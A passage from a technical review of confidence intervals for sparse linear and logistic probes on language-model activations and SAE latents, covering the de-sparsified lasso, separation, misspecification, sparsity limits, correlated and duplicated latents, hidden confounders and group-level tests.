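The correction is much better than the standard method, but its intervals still miss the non-zero weights too often. With a numeric target and the same candidates and weights, 500 examples were enough for 92.7% coverage. When the sample doubled, the average length of the logistic intervals for the non-zero weights rose from 0.42 to 0.46, although it should have fallen by about 30%. The intervals from 400 examples were probably too short because the heavier shrinkage caused the information to be overestimated.

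The results are worse when candidates outnumber examples. In *A Revisit to De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models*, Xia, Nan and Li (2020) simulated 300 examples with 500 candidates and varied one weight from 0 to 1.5. The bias of the corrected weight grew almost in proportion to the weight's true size. With five non-zero weights in total, coverage fell to about 50% as the varied weight approached 1.5.

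Xia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the assumption that each row of the inverse information matrix is sparse. In linear regression, that assumption concerns only how the candidates relate to each other. In logistic regression, the factors $w_i$ depend on every candidate with a non-zero weight, so two candidates that are unrelated given the rest may become related once these factors are included. They argue that the matrix will therefore rarely be sparse.

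This is unlikely to be the full explanation of their own simulations. They got similar results with independent candidates, where they acknowledge that the inverse is sparse if there are few non-zero weights. More generally, for normally distributed candidates with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the part of the inverse that concerns the candidates has the form

$$a\,\Sigma^{-1} + c\,\beta\beta^\top$$

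for some numbers $a$ and $c$. It is sparse whenever $\Sigma^{-1}$ and $\beta$ both are, as in their main design. The small sample and the curvature of the logistic function are more likely culprits there. For SAE latents, which are far from normal, the concern about sparse rows remains.

When there are fewer candidates than examples, the information matrix usually has an exact inverse, so nodewise regression is unnecessary. Xia, Nan and Li (2021), in *De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models with A Diverging Number of Covariates*, correct the lasso weights using this exact inverse. In simulations with 1,000 examples and up to 400 candidates, their method had less bias than the nodewise version and coverage closer to 95%. They generally advise against using the de-sparsified lasso for logistic regression when there are more candidates than examples.

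A probing researcher could follow this advice by filtering 16,384 latents down to 128 on one part of the data and applying the exact-inverse version to the rest. The intervals would then be for the submodel's weights. The theorem requires $p^2/n$ to approach zero, and with 128 latents and 4,096 examples this ratio is 4. But the ratio was 160 in the largest of these simulations, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

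### When the probe is nearly perfect

High accuracy makes logistic weights harder to estimate. If some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, a condition statisticians call separation, each doubling of its weights brings every fitted probability closer to its label and reduces the loss. The unpenalised weights therefore have no finite best value.

When a sample has at least as many candidate latents as examples, a probe can almost always separate the classes perfectly. With 16,384 latents and 1,024 examples, it can fit any labels, even random ones, unless some examples are redundant. The lasso penalty keeps the weights finite, but their size then depends heavily on its strength.

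Similar trouble can arise with fewer candidates. Xia and colleagues used 107 predictors to analyse lung cancer in 297 non-smokers, 56 of whom had the disease. Maximum likelihood gave one genetic variant a weight of −19.64, with a 95% interval from −6,705 to 6,666. The exact-inverse correction gave −1.28, with an interval from −3.92 to 1.35. This result is more useful, but it depends partly on the assumption that most weights are zero.

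If the classes separate in the whole population, the population weights do not exist, so a confidence interval has no true value to cover. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and it becomes less accurate as they approach those limits.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single latent. If the two classes are equally common and the latent is normally distributed in each, with standard deviation 1 and means $d$ apart, the population logistic weight is exactly $d$. The table shows the weight's standard error for 2,000 examples, calculated from the information matrix.

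| Accuracy of the best probe | Population weight | Standard error | Weight divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1 | 0.055 | 18 |
| 84% | 2 | 0.087 | 23 |
| 97.7% | 4 | 0.30 | 13 |
| 99.87% | 6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

In the last row, the best probe misclassifies only two or three of the 2,000 examples, and nearly all the information comes from those errors and a few other borderline cases. The ratio in the last column, the usual test statistic, falls from 23 to 3.7 even though the latent is a far better predictor. Walter Hauck and Allan Donner described this effect in 1977. A researcher who ranks latents by this ratio could rank a nearly perfect one below a mediocre one.

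One way to avoid the problem is to treat the label as a number, 0 or 1, and fit a linear regression. The best linear predictor exists even if the classes separate perfectly. The latent in the last row of the table has a weight of 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.001. This weight is a coefficient in a linear approximation to the label, not a change in log-odds. The linear model is certainly wrong, because a straight line eventually goes below 0 or above 1 and a probability can't, so the intervals need a theory that doesn't assume the model is correct.

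### Intervals when the model is wrong

In *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015) let the target be any function of the candidates plus independent noise, $Y = f(X) + \xi$, and construct confidence intervals for the population weights $\beta$ of the best linear approximation. The error $\varepsilon = Y - X^\top\beta$ includes both the noise and the part of $f(X)$ that the linear approximation misses. It is uncorrelated with every candidate, but its mean may still depend on their values.

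The corrected weights need no change. Their standard error does, because the usual formula assumes that the error varies by the same amount whatever the value of the candidate. With $Z_j$ again for the nodewise residuals and $\hat\varepsilon_i$ for the lasso residuals, the usual and robust formulas are

$$\frac{\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{\sum_i Z_{ij}^2}}{|Z_j^\top X_j|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat\varepsilon_i^2 Z_{ij}^2}}{|Z_j^\top X_j|} .$$

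The robust formula also subtracts the average of $\hat\varepsilon_i Z_{ij}$ before squaring, which usually makes little difference. Statisticians call the formula a sandwich estimator because in matrix form the squared residuals appear between two copies of the inverse, as in the logistic standard error above.

The usual standard error can be much too small. For example, a probe might have one standard normal latent $X$ and a target $Y = 0.1X + 0.5(X^2-1) + \xi$, where $\xi$ is normal with variance 1. The population weight is 0.1, because the squared term has no covariance with $X$. But the line fits worst where $X$ is far from zero, and those examples have the most influence on the slope. The right standard error is therefore 1.53 times the usual one, and the usual 95% intervals cover the weight only 80% of the time.

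The robust formula assumes that a repeated sample would contain new inputs. This assumption suits probing, where researchers usually want to generalise beyond the prompts they used. If the same prompts appeared in every sample, the curvature would not vary, and the error would not average to zero for those prompts.

A population weight can be hard to interpret even when its interval is valid. For jointly normal candidates, Bühlmann and van de Geer proved that a non-zero weight implies that the true function $f$ involves that candidate. The converse fails in one of their examples, where the term $5\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$ depends strongly on two candidates but gives both a population weight of zero.

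Without normality, even the first implication can fail. Suppose a label depends only on the square of latent 1, and latent 2 is roughly proportional to that square. Latent 2 then has a non-zero population weight because it helps a linear probe approximate the square. An interval for this weight that excludes zero would be correct for the best linear probe, but it would wrongly suggest that latent 2 helps determine the label.

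The same mechanism affects sparsity. If $f$ depends on three candidates and all candidates are jointly normal, at most three population weights are non-zero. If the candidates are not normal but fall into independent blocks of ten, the approximation can give non-zero weight to every candidate in the blocks containing those three, which allows as many as 30 non-zero weights. Bühlmann and van de Geer also cover weights that are only approximately sparse, with many small entries, as long as a measure of their total size is small enough.

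### Tests that survive a wrong outcome model

A test of whether a latent adds anything can rest on weaker assumptions than an estimate of how much it adds. Shah and Bühlmann (2019), in *Double-estimation-friendly inference for high-dimensional misspecified models*, consider the hypothesis that the target is independent of a candidate given all the others. They show that a slightly modified de-sparsified lasso gives a valid test if a sparse linear model holds for either the target or the candidate, regressed on the other candidates. The researcher does not need to know which of the two models is right.

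The test uses all the other candidates to predict the target and, separately, the candidate being tested, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. If the model for the target is badly wrong, its residuals still contain some function of the other candidates. But if the model for the candidate is right, its residuals can't be predicted from the other candidates, so their product with that function averages to zero.

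Shah and Bühlmann illustrate the principle with ordinary least squares and ten measurements on 442 diabetes patients. They generated an eleventh variable as a linear function of the ten plus noise, and a target that depended only on the ten, in a strongly nonlinear way. Over 500 simulations, the eleventh variable's test statistic closely followed a standard normal distribution, even though the linear model for the target was wrong.

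The usual intervals lack this protection because the argument above depends on the hypothesis that the candidate has no effect, and an interval must be valid even when it has one. Shah and Bühlmann found that de-sparsified intervals rely heavily on a sparse linear model for the target. Inverting the test can improve coverage. This means subtracting $\theta$ times the candidate from the target for each possible effect $\theta$, testing whether the candidate still has an effect on the remainder, and keeping every $\theta$ for which the test finds none. The resulting interval has the right coverage even if the other candidates affect the target in an arbitrary way, but the effect of the candidate of interest must still be linear.

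For SAE latents, a linear model of one latent given the others is not obviously more believable than a linear model of the label, because many latents are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. The approach also allows a logistic model for the candidate latent, so a researcher could test whether the latent is active instead of using its exact value.

### How few non-zero weights are few enough

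All these interval results require the number of non-zero population weights, $s_0$, to be small compared with $\sqrt n/\log p$, or to meet a stricter condition. The table gives this benchmark for $p = 16{,}384$ candidates, where the natural logarithm $\log p$ is 9.7. The last column gives a weaker benchmark that applies in special cases.

| Examples | $\sqrt n/\log p$ | $n/(\log p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
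| 1,024 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4,096 | 6.6 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 1,062 |
| 1,000,000 | 103 | 10,619 |

The theorems leave out constants and show only that the remainder vanishes as $s_0$ becomes small relative to the benchmark, so these figures are not cut-offs. With 4,096 examples, two non-zero weights might be few enough, but 20 are clearly too many. Janková and van de Geer's theorem for logistic regression is stricter. It requires $s^{3/2}$ to be small relative to the same benchmark, where $s$ bounds both the number of non-zero weights and the number of non-zero entries in each row of the inverse information matrix. The benchmark for $s$ itself is therefore only 3.5 with 4,096 examples and 10 with 100,000.

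Filtering the candidates first helps surprisingly little, because the benchmark depends on $p$ only through $\log p$. With 4,096 examples, cutting 16,384 latents to 1,024 raises the benchmark from 6.6 to 9.2. Adding labelled examples helps more, but raising the benchmark tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

A cleverer method cannot remove this limit in general. Tony Cai and Zijian Guo proved in 2017 that, in linear regression with normally distributed candidates of unknown covariance, any interval that is valid for all weight vectors with up to $k$ non-zero entries must have an expected length of at least the order of

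$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{k\log p}{n} .$$

The first term is the usual sampling error. Ignoring constants, the second term is larger than the first when $k$ exceeds $\sqrt n/\log p$. With 4,096 examples and $k = 66$, it is ten times as large.

Ideally, an interval would be short when the true weights are sparse and longer when they are not. Cai and Guo showed that no interval can adapt this way once $k$ is well above $\sqrt n/\log p$. To remain valid with 66 non-zero weights, an interval has to be long even if only two are non-zero. We cannot estimate the sparsity from the data accurately enough to justify a shorter interval, so the sparsity assumption has to come from outside the data.

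Knowledge about the candidates can partly take its place. In 2018, Javanmard and Montanari studied linear regression with normally distributed candidates and a known covariance matrix. They proved that the corrected weights are approximately normal if $s_0$ is small compared with $n/(\log p)^2$, the benchmark in the last column of the table. The same holds if the covariance matrix is unknown but can be estimated well enough, for instance because each candidate depends directly on only a few others. This is consistent with Cai and Guo's limit, which applies when no such structure is available.

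That result is attractive for probing because estimating the covariance of activations doesn't require labels. A researcher with 4,096 labelled prompts could estimate it by running the network on millions of unlabelled ones, provided they come from the same population. It is an open question whether the weaker condition then applies to SAE latents, since the proof relies on normality.

### Several tokens from one text

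So far $n$ has meant the number of independent examples. If a researcher records activations at 100 tokens in each of 1,000 texts, the table has 100,000 rows, but they are not independent, because tokens from the same text share a topic, an author and often a label. The standard error of weight $j$ depends on the correlation between the products $\varepsilon_i Z_{ij}$ of different tokens. If that correlation is 0.1 within a text, the variance of the estimate is $1 + 99\times 0.1 = 10.9$ times what the formula for independent examples gives, and nominal 95% intervals based on that formula would cover the weight about 45% of the time.

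Adding up the products within each text before squaring them corrects the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_j = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\big(\sum_{i\in g}\hat\varepsilon_i Z_{ij}\big)^2}}{|Z_j^\top X_j|},$$

where $g$ runs over the texts. This does not turn 100,000 tokens into 100,000 independent examples for the sparsity condition. In the worst case, when tokens from one text are almost copies of each other, the relevant $n$ is 1,000 and the benchmark is 3.3 instead of 33. Using only the last token of each text, as many probes do, avoids the problem, unless the prompts themselves are variations on a few templates.

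Adamek, Smeekes and Wilms (2022), in *Lasso Inference for High-Dimensional Time Series*, proved that a version of the de-sparsified lasso works for dependent data, including when the linear model is misspecified or the weights are only approximately sparse. Their standard errors add the covariances between the products at nearby times. They designed the theory for economic series, in which the influence of a shock fades with time. The theory could suit a probe on one very long document, but a text's topic may influence its last token as much as its first. When there are many separate texts, it is more natural to treat each text as a group.

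### Non-zero means and rare latents

SAE latents are usually zero or positive, so their averages are above zero. Zantye, Rajwade and Srivastava (2026), in *A Debiased LASSO Estimator for Design Matrices with Non-zero Mean Elements*, point out that the standard guarantees assume averages of zero. Their motivating examples are optical imaging and pooled medical tests, where the entries of the table are often all 0 or 1. They subtract groups of rows from one another to cancel the common average, and show that this gives corrected weights with a lower variance than the standard method. For a linear probe with a constant, it is simpler to subtract each latent's average before fitting. In a logistic probe, the nodewise regressions should also include the constant, because the factors $w_i$ change the averages.

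Heavy tails are harder to remove. For example, a latent might equal 1 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, it is about −0.1 most of the time and about 10 when active. The average fourth power of its values is 98, compared with 3 for a normal variable. In a sample of 1,024 examples, it is active about ten times, so the standard error for its weight depends largely on ten residuals. A normal approximation based on so few is questionable whatever the total sample size.

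Voltarelli and Oliveira (2026), in *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions*, show that rescaling every candidate by its sample mean and standard deviation, as many researchers do anyway, makes it possible to drop the usual assumption of light tails. The price is a stricter sparsity condition, in which $s_0$ must be small compared with

$$\frac{n^{1/2-1/q-1/r}}{\log p} .$$

The numbers $q$ and $r$ are larger when one assumes that higher powers of the candidates and errors have finite averages. If both are 16, the benchmark for 16,384 latents is 2.3 with 4,096 examples and 7.7 with 100,000. If both are 8, the benchmark is 0.8 with 4,096 examples and 1.8 with 100,000, so even one non-zero weight would be too many to count as few.

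One of their two methods also allows the linear model to be slightly wrong. The mean squared approximation error has to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, which rules out a fixed amount of curvature like that in the earlier example. Both methods still assume that the examples are independent and that the fourth powers of the rescaled candidates have a bounded average. A dictionary with ever rarer latents would break the second assumption. None of these extensions covers a logistic probe with rare latents and several tokens per text.

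### Sparsity depends on the basis

Whether a probe has few non-zero weights depends partly on the coordinates the researcher uses to describe the activations. Suppose a label depends on only one of 4,096 coordinates, with a weight of 1. Rotating the coordinate axes loses no information, and the best linear probe makes the same predictions afterwards. But its weights might now be 1/64 on each of the 4,096 new coordinates, because rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in both cases.

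With 4,096 examples, coordinates of variance 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of each weight would also be at least about 1/64. A single weight 64 standard errors from zero in one basis becomes thousands of weights one standard error from zero in the other. The weaker definitions of sparsity don't help, because the sum of the absolute weights has risen from 1 to 64, and Bühlmann and van de Geer require that sum to be small compared with $\sqrt{n/\log p}$, which is 22 here.

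Neurons are a more promising basis for sparse weights than the coordinates of the residual stream, but superposition may spread a feature over hundreds of neurons. If it does, the best linear probe needs many non-zero weights, some to detect the feature and others to cancel interference from unrelated features. The claim that a few neurons predict a model's hallucinations therefore depends partly on the relevant features not being spread over many neurons.

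Some evidence suggests that SAEs could provide a better basis. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, learned sets of directions for the activations of several small language models and estimated how many were needed to represent each activation. They first checked their measures on artificial data with a known answer. The models' token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) needed clearly fewer directions than random normal data. In four versions of the language model BERT, activations were sparsest in the first and last layers.

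But this kind of sparsity means that few features are active in any one input, whereas the theory of intervals requires that few features matter for the label across all inputs. For example, an SAE might have a separate latent for each of about 200 countries. A typical text would activate only one or two of these latents, yet the best probe for whether a text mentions any country would need about 200 non-zero weights. That is 30 times the benchmark at 4,096 examples and six times the benchmark at 100,000.

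## What correlation between candidates does to the intervals, 2015 onwards

Activations can fail the theory's conditions even when few population weights are non-zero. Many candidates are strongly correlated because the same texts activate them. This correlation makes valid intervals wider, which no method can avoid. It can also shift an interval away from its target, so that coverage fails even though the interval looks precise.

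### Partial variance and width

In large samples, the standard error of a corrected weight is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}_j \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\tau_j^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\tau_j^2$ is the partial variance of candidate $j$. For two candidates with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the partial variance is $1-\rho^2$. The table shows the consequences for 2,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1.

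| Correlation | Partial variance | Half-width of 95% interval | Data needed to match uncorrelated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.044 | 1× |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.051 | 1.3× |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.073 | 2.8× |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.140 | 10× |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.311 | 50× |

Moderate correlation widens the intervals only slightly, but the widening grows steeply as the correlation approaches 1. Adding candidates can lower a latent's partial variance but never raise it. For example, when two latents have a correlation of 0.95, each has a partial variance of 0.0975, and adding a third latent that has a correlation of 0.95 with both lowers this to 0.074. A larger dictionary of SAE latents can therefore widen the interval for a latent whose own values have not changed, unless the new latents explain enough of the target to reduce $\sigma$.

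### The running example solved

The running example has 2,000 data points, two latents with a correlation of 0.95, and true weights of 0.1 and 0. Least squares gives each weight a standard error of $1/\sqrt{2000\times 0.0975} = 0.072$ and an interval with a half-width of 0.140. These intervals have the right coverage, but they rarely show which latent has the nonzero weight.

Latent 1's interval excludes zero in only 29% of samples. In 69% of samples, neither interval excludes zero. In about 2.5%, only latent 2's interval excludes zero, which points to the wrong latent. If the latents were uncorrelated, latent 1's interval would exclude zero in 99% of samples.

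The lasso can select latent 1 alone in up to 64% of samples, but it does so by favouring short lists, and its output does not show whether a given sample is one of the other 36%.

The sum of the two weights is much easier to estimate. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.95, so when one is too high the other is usually too low by a similar amount. The variance of the sum is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{1+\rho} = \frac{1.026}{2000},$$

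which gives a half-width of 0.044, almost the same as for a single uncorrelated latent. The interval for the sum excludes zero in 99% of samples.

Suppose the estimated weights on two correlated latents are 0.03 and 0.07. Their separate intervals run from −0.11 to 0.17 and from −0.07 to 0.21. Both include zero, so a researcher who reported only these intervals might conclude that neither latent helps to predict the label. But the interval for the sum of the weights runs from 0.06 to 0.14, which is clear evidence that at least one latent does.

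Estimating latent 1's own weight as precisely as if the latents were uncorrelated would take about 20,500 examples. A different estimator would not remove the need for the extra examples, because least squares is already efficient.

### Exact duplicates

If two latents always have the same value, each has zero partial variance, and only the sum of their weights has a definite value. More data will not determine the separate weights.

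The de-sparsified lasso's intervals may stay narrow even when two candidates are duplicates. For two duplicates with variance 1, nodewise regression with penalty $\lambda_j$ gives a weight of $1-\lambda_j$, a residual variance of $\lambda_j^2$ and a $\hat\tau_j^2$ of $\lambda_j$. The variance factor $\hat\Omega_{jj}$ is therefore $\lambda_j^2/\lambda_j^2 = 1$, the same as for an uncorrelated candidate. With 2,000 examples, both duplicates get intervals with a half-width of 0.044. If the lasso has dropped both, each corrected weight estimates the sum of the two true weights, so a pair with a total weight of 0.1 appears as two latents with a weight of 0.1 each.

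Javanmard and Montanari's version behaves differently because its convex program caps the share of each weight's error that can carry over to another weight. If two candidates are exact duplicates, no solution can satisfy a cap below one half. In Smith's description of the algorithm, if the program has no solution for even one candidate, the identity matrix replaces the approximate inverse for all of them. One pair of duplicates among 16,384 latents would therefore remove the adjustment for correlation from every latent.

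Duplicates are easy to find before fitting, so a researcher can remove one of each pair and interpret the remaining weight as the pair's total.

### Narrow intervals in the wrong place

Near-duplicates can cause a similar failure. Suppose the two latents of the running example belong to a set of 16,384 candidates, still with 2,000 examples. Theorem 2.1 of van de Geer and colleagues would then require a lasso penalty of about 0.20 or more, and at that penalty the lasso drops both latents in almost every sample. The correction for latent 1 is still right on average, but latent 2's corrected weight includes some of the error in latent 1's lasso weight. The table shows the results for latent 2, whose true weight is 0, if none of the other candidates matters.

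| Nodewise penalty | Half-width | Average estimate for latent 2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0.140 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.034 | 89% |
| 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.052 | 72% |
| 0.20 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 33% |

The interval gets narrower as it becomes less reliable. Only the first row's width correctly reflects how little information the data contain about the weight. In the other rows, the nodewise penalty leaves part of the correlation in place, and the standard error does not include the resulting bias.

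The remainder bound has the same pattern. Measured in standard errors, van de Geer and colleagues' bound for candidate $j$ is

$$8\sqrt n\;\frac{\lambda_j}{\tilde\tau_j}\;\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\;\frac{s_0}{\phi_0^2},$$

where $\tilde\tau_j^2$ is the residual variance of the nodewise regression. This variance is small when the other candidates predict candidate $j$ well. Near-duplicates of a relevant candidate also reduce the compatibility constant $\phi_0^2$, which is only 0.0975 in the running example. Together, the two effects make the bound about 33 times as large as for uncorrelated latents with the same penalties. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theory offers correspondingly less reassurance.

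A researcher can check for this problem by estimating the partial variance $\tau_j^2$ from unlabelled text. If a reported standard error is far below $\sigma/\sqrt{n\tau_j^2}$, the nodewise penalty has probably reduced variance by adding bias.

### Relevant candidates that both regressions miss

The bias can also occur at correlations below 0.95. In *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) studied what happens when the lasso drops other candidates that matter. Omitted-variable bias is the error that arises when a regression leaves out a variable related to both the target and the candidate of interest, so that the candidate's estimated weight includes some of the omitted variable's effect.

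Most of their numbers are for the post double lasso, a close relative of the de-sparsified lasso. This method runs two lassos, one regressing the target on the other candidates (the controls) and one regressing the candidate of interest on the same controls. It then uses least squares to regress the target on the candidate of interest and every control that either lasso selected, so a relevant control is left out only if both lassos dropped it.

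Their basic simulation had 500 examples and 200 independent controls. Five of the controls had a weight of 1 in the equation for the target and also in the equation for the candidate of interest, whose own true weight was 0. The noise in both equations had variance 1. Wüthrich and Zhu changed only the standard deviation of the controls:

- At 0.05, the lassos almost always dropped all five relevant controls, but these varied too little to cause much bias.
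- At 0.15, the lassos still dropped all five with very high probability, and the bias was large relative to the standard deviation of the estimate.
- At 0.5, the lassos nearly always kept all five, and the estimate was approximately unbiased.

The size of the bias in the middle case follows from the design. Without the five controls, least squares gives the candidate of interest an average weight of

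$$\frac{5\times 0.15^2}{1+5\times 0.15^2} = 0.10$$

instead of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. A nominal 95% interval would cover the true weight only about 38% of the time. Yet each relevant control has a correlation of just 0.14 with the candidate of interest, and a regression that included all five would have an interval only about 5% wider than if they were uncorrelated with it. Here the unavoidable cost of correlation is small and the failure of the method is large.

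More data helps, but weaker signals then cause the same problem. With 10,000 examples and 4,000 controls, the lassos again missed all five relevant controls when the standard deviation was 0.05. The same calculation gives a bias of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.010. The sparsity ratio $s_0\log p/\sqrt n$, counting those five controls, is 0.41, which might have seemed small enough.

These simulations used a penalty from theory that requires knowing the true noise level. With a popular penalty that can be computed from the data, the bias reached about twice the standard deviation at 200 examples and was still comparable to it at 1,000. Increasing that penalty by 50% raised the bias above four standard deviations at 200 examples. Halving the penalty worked well when the true weight of interest was 0 but could cause bias otherwise, so Wüthrich and Zhu found no simple rule for choosing it.

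They also derive bounds on this bias for van de Geer and colleagues' de-sparsified lasso, in which it comes from the leak described earlier.

Rare SAE latents are likely to cause this problem. The latent in the earlier example, active on 1% of inputs, has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even a weight of 1 gives the lasso a weak signal. Wüthrich and Zhu name categories with few observations as a common cause of low variability in economics. Rescaling the candidates does not help, because whether the lasso finds a candidate depends on the product of its weight and standard deviation, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

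They recommend raising the penalties by 50% to see whether the estimate changes, and always including controls that prior knowledge suggests are relevant. When there are fewer candidates than examples, they suggest least squares with standard errors designed for many controls. In their simulations, least squares was unbiased, and its intervals had close to the stated coverage but were somewhat wider.

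### Factors shared by many candidates

Correlation can also come from a factor that moves thousands of candidates together, such as the length, language or source of a text. Suppose every candidate is the sum of a common factor and its own part, $X_j = H + E_j$, where $H$ and all the $E_j$ are independent with variance 1. The best linear prediction of one candidate from 999 others gives each of the 999 a weight of about 0.001, because averaging them is the best way to estimate $H$.

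This breaks the row-sparsity assumption, as equal correlations did in the earlier simulations. Adamek and colleagues allow the nodewise weights to be only approximately sparse, but that condition is hardest to meet when many weights are equally small.

Language models have dominant directions in their activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the first principal component, the direction with the most variance, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at particular token positions.

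How much this matters depends on the model and the token. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces the component's share from 97% to 3%, so a probe on the last token would largely avoid the component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token.

A large share of the variance does not prove that many candidates are correlated. If a few coordinates account for that share, the others may be almost uncorrelated with one another after rescaling.

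An SAE can spread a dominant direction across many latents. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents per model that jointly reconstruct such a direction, while the parts of these latents that point elsewhere can cancel. These latents are probably correlated with one another, although this is inferred from their directions rather than measured. They also change when the SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start.

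Removing the direction before training the SAE, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, made the top latents far more reproducible in the affected models. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match. Across the whole dictionary, the share with a match stayed between 44% and 68%.

### The doubly debiased lasso

A shared factor does more damage if it also affects the target directly. Suppose half the prompts come from exams and half from online chats, and the source affects the label as well as thousands of latents. If the source is not among the candidates, it is a hidden confounder. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes that this biases both regressions in the de-sparsified lasso, the one for the target and the one for the candidate.

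Guo, Ćevid and Bühlmann (2020), in *Doubly Debiased Lasso*, developed a correction for this case. Their model is

$$Y = \beta^\top X + \phi^\top H + e, \qquad X = \Psi^\top H + E,$$

where $H$ contains a few hidden factors, $\Psi$ and $\phi$ describe their effects on the candidates and the target, and $E$ is the part of the candidates that the factors do not explain. The aim is an interval for $\beta_j$, the weight of candidate $j$ with the hidden factors held fixed.

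This is not quite the population weight. The best linear predictor from the candidates alone has weights $\beta + b$, where

$$b = \Sigma^{-1}\Psi^\top\phi$$

and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the candidates. In the earlier example of a common factor, with 1,000 candidates and an effect of 1 on the target, every $b_j$ equals 1/1001. Each is negligible, but together they reproduce 99.9% of the variance that the factor contributes to the target. Because many candidates share the factor's effect, an interval for $\beta_j$ also serves as an interval for the population weight in this example. The difference of 0.001 is far smaller than the sampling error at 2,000 examples, whose standard deviation is at least 0.022.

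The method has three steps:

1. Decompose the table of candidate values into its principal directions, and shrink the largest singular values (which measure the spread along each direction) to the median one. Transform the targets to match, then fit the lasso to the transformed data.
2. For candidate $j$, apply the same kind of trimming, $P$, based on all the other candidates. Run the nodewise lasso on the transformed data and let $Z_j$ be the part of the candidate that it fails to predict.
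3. Compute

$$\hat\beta_j = \frac{(PZ_j)^\top P\,\big(y - X_{-j}\hat\beta^{\text{init}}_{-j}\big)}{(PZ_j)^\top P X_j},$$

where $\hat\beta^{\text{init}}$ contains the lasso weights from the first step.

Without $P$, the formula in the last step is Zhang and Zhang's version of the de-sparsified lasso. Trimming works because the combined effect of the hidden factors lies mostly along the directions with the largest singular values. Shrinking half of the singular values discards some information, which at most doubles the variance when there are more candidates than examples. This increase in variance disappears if the researcher trims a smaller and smaller share as the sample grows.

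The theory assumes that there are few hidden factors and that each affects many candidates. The weights in $\beta$ must be about as sparse as for the ordinary method. The unshared parts $E$ must also not be nearly redundant, so trimming does not help with two latents that are near-duplicates for reasons other than the hidden factors.

The number of candidates must also be large relative to $q\,n\log p$, where $q$ is the number of hidden factors. With 16,384 latents and 1,024 examples, that quantity is about 9,900 for one factor and 29,800 for three. Guo and colleagues give a weaker condition that applies if the error in the linear model for $Y$ is independent of the candidates. Under that condition, with five non-zero weights and three factors, the number of candidates must be large relative to about 4,700.

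Guo and colleagues simulated three hidden factors and five non-zero weights. The new method had much less bias and better coverage than the ordinary one, even when each factor affected only 5% of the candidates. Coverage could still fall below 95% when candidates greatly outnumbered examples, and also when there were few candidates, because bias from the hidden factors then remained.

Guo and colleagues also ran a simulation relevant to probes without hidden confounding. They removed the factors' direct effect on the target but left the candidates correlated through those factors. Their method still had better coverage than the ordinary one, but slightly more variance. When the candidates were uncorrelated and there was no confounding, the two methods performed about equally well.

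On expression data for 12,646 genes from 706 people, the new method found far fewer significant genes than the ordinary one. After Guo and colleagues adjusted the data for 65 known proxies for confounding, the two methods' p-values became much more similar, which suggests that many of the ordinary method's extra findings were due to confounding. But with either method, the adjustment greatly changed which genes ranked as most significant, so the new method did not make short lists of genes reliable.

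The method suits probes with numeric targets, but its theory does not cover logistic probes. When the researcher knows the factor, such as the source of each prompt, including that factor as an unpenalised candidate is simpler.

### Claims about groups

The running example allowed a firm conclusion about the pair of latents but not about either one alone. Several methods test groups of any size in this way, using different measures of a group's effect.

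The largest standardised weight in the group is a poor choice here. Simultaneous intervals based on it, like those from Zhang and Cheng's bootstrap, exclude zero for at least one of the two latents in only 27% of samples. They are wide for the same reason as the separate intervals.

In 2015, Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a group bound, which uses linear programming to compute a lower confidence limit for the sum of the absolute weights in a group. It requires no assumption about how the candidates are correlated. It can succeed when separate intervals fail because the sum of the absolute weights is at least as large as the absolute value of their ordinary sum. In the running example, if the pair's estimated sum is 0.10, its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.063. The pair's absolute weights therefore add up to at least 0.063 at the same confidence level, however the weight is divided between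 them. The bound can show that a group matters, but it gives no upper limit on the total.

In 2021, Zijian Guo, Claude Renaux, Peter Bühlmann and Tony Cai published intervals for a different quantity,

$$Q_G = \beta_G^\top\,\Sigma_{GG}\,\beta_G ,$$

where $\beta_G$ contains the population weights of the group and $\Sigma_{GG}$ is its covariance matrix. This is the variance of the group's contribution to the prediction. In the running example it is 0.01 whether the weights are 0.1 and 0 or 0 and 0.1, and 0.00975 if both are 0.05. The data do not need to show how the weight is divided in order to determine $Q_G$ well.

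Their estimator starts from the lasso and corrects the bias in its estimate of $Q_G$ as a whole. The test is valid for groups of any size. When a group has no effect, the usual variance estimate is close to zero, so they add a small amount to it to prevent false positives. The method still needs a sparse linear model.

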